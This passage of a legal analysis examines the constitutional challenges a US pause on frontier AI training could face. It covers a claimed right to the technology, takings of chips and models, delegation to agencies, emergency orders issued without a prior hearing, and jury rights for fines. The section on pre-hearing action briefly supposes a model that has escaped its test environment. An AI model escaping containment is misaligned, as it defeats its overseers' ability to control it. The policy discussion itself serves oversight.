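Congress could reduce the legal risk by defining the danger in terms of physical harm or cyberattacks and expressly protecting papers, source code and public discussion. For a ban on publishing weights, it should also copy the safeguards that the Supreme Court required of film censors in Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Those safeguards would require officials to decide within a short fixed period, go to court quickly and bear the burden of proof.

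### Do users have a right to the technology?

The Abigail Alliance, a patient advocacy group, argued that terminally ill patients with no other options had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed Phase 1 trials but lacked FDA approval. A panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006. The full court reversed that decision 8 to 2 in Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach (2007) because it found no such right in American history and tradition. The FDA's rules therefore needed only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

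If dying patients have no fundamental right to a drug that might save them, a company or its customers would struggle to establish a right to train a larger model. The two dissenters thought the majority had defined the right too narrowly and ignored a much older right to preserve one's life. That argument would help a patient who needed an AI system for treatment but do little for a developer. A pause could exempt existing medical systems, which would remove the most sympathetic plaintiffs.

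Abigail Alliance does not resolve the speech and property objections to a pause. The case concerned a claimed right to obtain a product, so the court had no reason to decide whether making one was speech or whether a halt took someone's property. The court also relied on a long history of drug safety regulation, and AI has no comparable history. That difference matters less than it may seem, because the developer would have to show that the right it claims has a basis in history.

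### Does a long pause take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer would argue that a pause leaves it with billions of dollars of idle chips and a half-trained model whose value falls every month. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example cost $1.2 million a day at $2 an hour each. A provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act could together last up to 135 days, which would cost $162 million if the chips stayed idle.

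But a developer could often use the chips to serve existing models or rent them out, so its loss might be much smaller. Courts also rarely treat a temporary limit on use as a taking. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the Supreme Court held that 32 months of building bans around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

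Owners of land generally have more protection against regulation than owners of commercial goods. In Andrus v. Allard (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned, partly because the traders could keep the feathers. A developer that could keep its weights and chips during a pause would be in a similar position. It would have a much stronger takings claim if officials seized the weights.

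Even a successful takings claim would normally win the developer compensation without ending the pause. Congress could limit what the government might owe by setting a maximum period for the pause, letting developers use their chips for other work, and not automatically requiring them to delete models. It should also keep filings confidential, because the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that revealing a company's trade secrets can be a taking if the government had promised to protect them.

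### How much may Congress leave to the agency?

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, so when it leaves decisions to an agency, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass. When the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), it had not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935.

A developer could still hope for a stricter test. In the tariff case, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested treating the limit on delegation as partly a due process matter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). On that view, judges might examine more closely a law that let an official stop a company from using its own property. The government could answer that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, and that Congress has long left technical safety decisions to agencies.

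The FRONTIER Act would probably pass the existing test, because it defines the catastrophic risk that an emergency order requires. A law that let the Secretary stop any AI project "in the public interest" would be more vulnerable in court, though the FDA has a hold ground much like it. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA* quotes Roberts' opinion that Congress had delegated tariff powers "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits", such as caps on the tariffs' size and duration. A pause law could follow that pattern by naming training, setting a threshold in computing operations and limiting each order to a fixed number of days.

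Vague wording is a separate problem when the penalty is prison, because due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill's pause gives that notice because it sets a numerical threshold, but its permanent ban on superintelligence may not. Congress could limit criminal penalties to people who defied a written order or knowingly crossed the threshold.

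An agency acting under a clear and constitutional statute can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an arbitrary decision, and Lin found the Pentagon's label arbitrary as well as unlawful. The written findings required by the FRONTIER Act would help the government defend a pause. A similar duty in the AI Kill Switch Act would give judges a record to review and make officials test their reasoning before acting.

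### May the agency act before a hearing?

The government usually has to offer a company a hearing before interfering with its property. The best precedent for acting before a hearing comes from coal mining. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if a violation endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Mining companies argued that they were entitled to a hearing first. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association (1981), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the danger justified immediate action and the companies could get prompt review afterwards.

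The mining law provided for very fast review. An operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. A stop-work order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. Inspectors also had to see the site and then apply a fairly specific standard, which reduced the chance of a mistaken order.

A developer would try to distinguish Hodel by arguing that an inspector can see a collapsing slope, while an AI agency would have to predict what a model might do. That objection is fair against an order based on a remote forecast, but weaker if a model has already escaped from its test environment, as in the earlier example, because officials would have an actual event to investigate.

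The two Anthropic rulings show that judges can disagree about urgency even when the facts are much the same. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. The D.C. Circuit excused the missing hearing because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, even though the government kept using Claude after declaring it a risk. Another court might give that continued use more weight, so an agency relying on urgency should record its reasons and, if it uses the same system elsewhere, explain why that use is safe.

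The FRONTIER Act's procedure looks defensible under Hodel, though its 30-day wait for a hearing decision is slower than the mining law's process. A five-day ruling on temporary relief would bring the bill closer to that law. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to defend because it has no procedure for lifting orders. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a full hearing but violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. A company could cite that case to challenge an order that remained in force after the danger had passed.

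A legislature or agency that makes a general rule for many people normally does not owe each of them an individual hearing. That principle would help defend a pause that Congress imposed on all training runs above a threshold. But a court might see an order that stopped six developers because of their particular methods as closer to six individual decisions, so the safest course would be to give each developer the short hearing suggested earlier for class orders.

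Fines require more procedural protection than temporary stops. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the securities regulator accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties. A developer fined under the AI Kill Switch Act would probably claim the same right, because Homeland Security could impose the fine itself. The government could answer that AI safety duties are new and unlike the common-law fraud on which the Court relied in Jarkesy. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting the agency stop a training run immediately but requiring it to sue in federal court to collect a fine.
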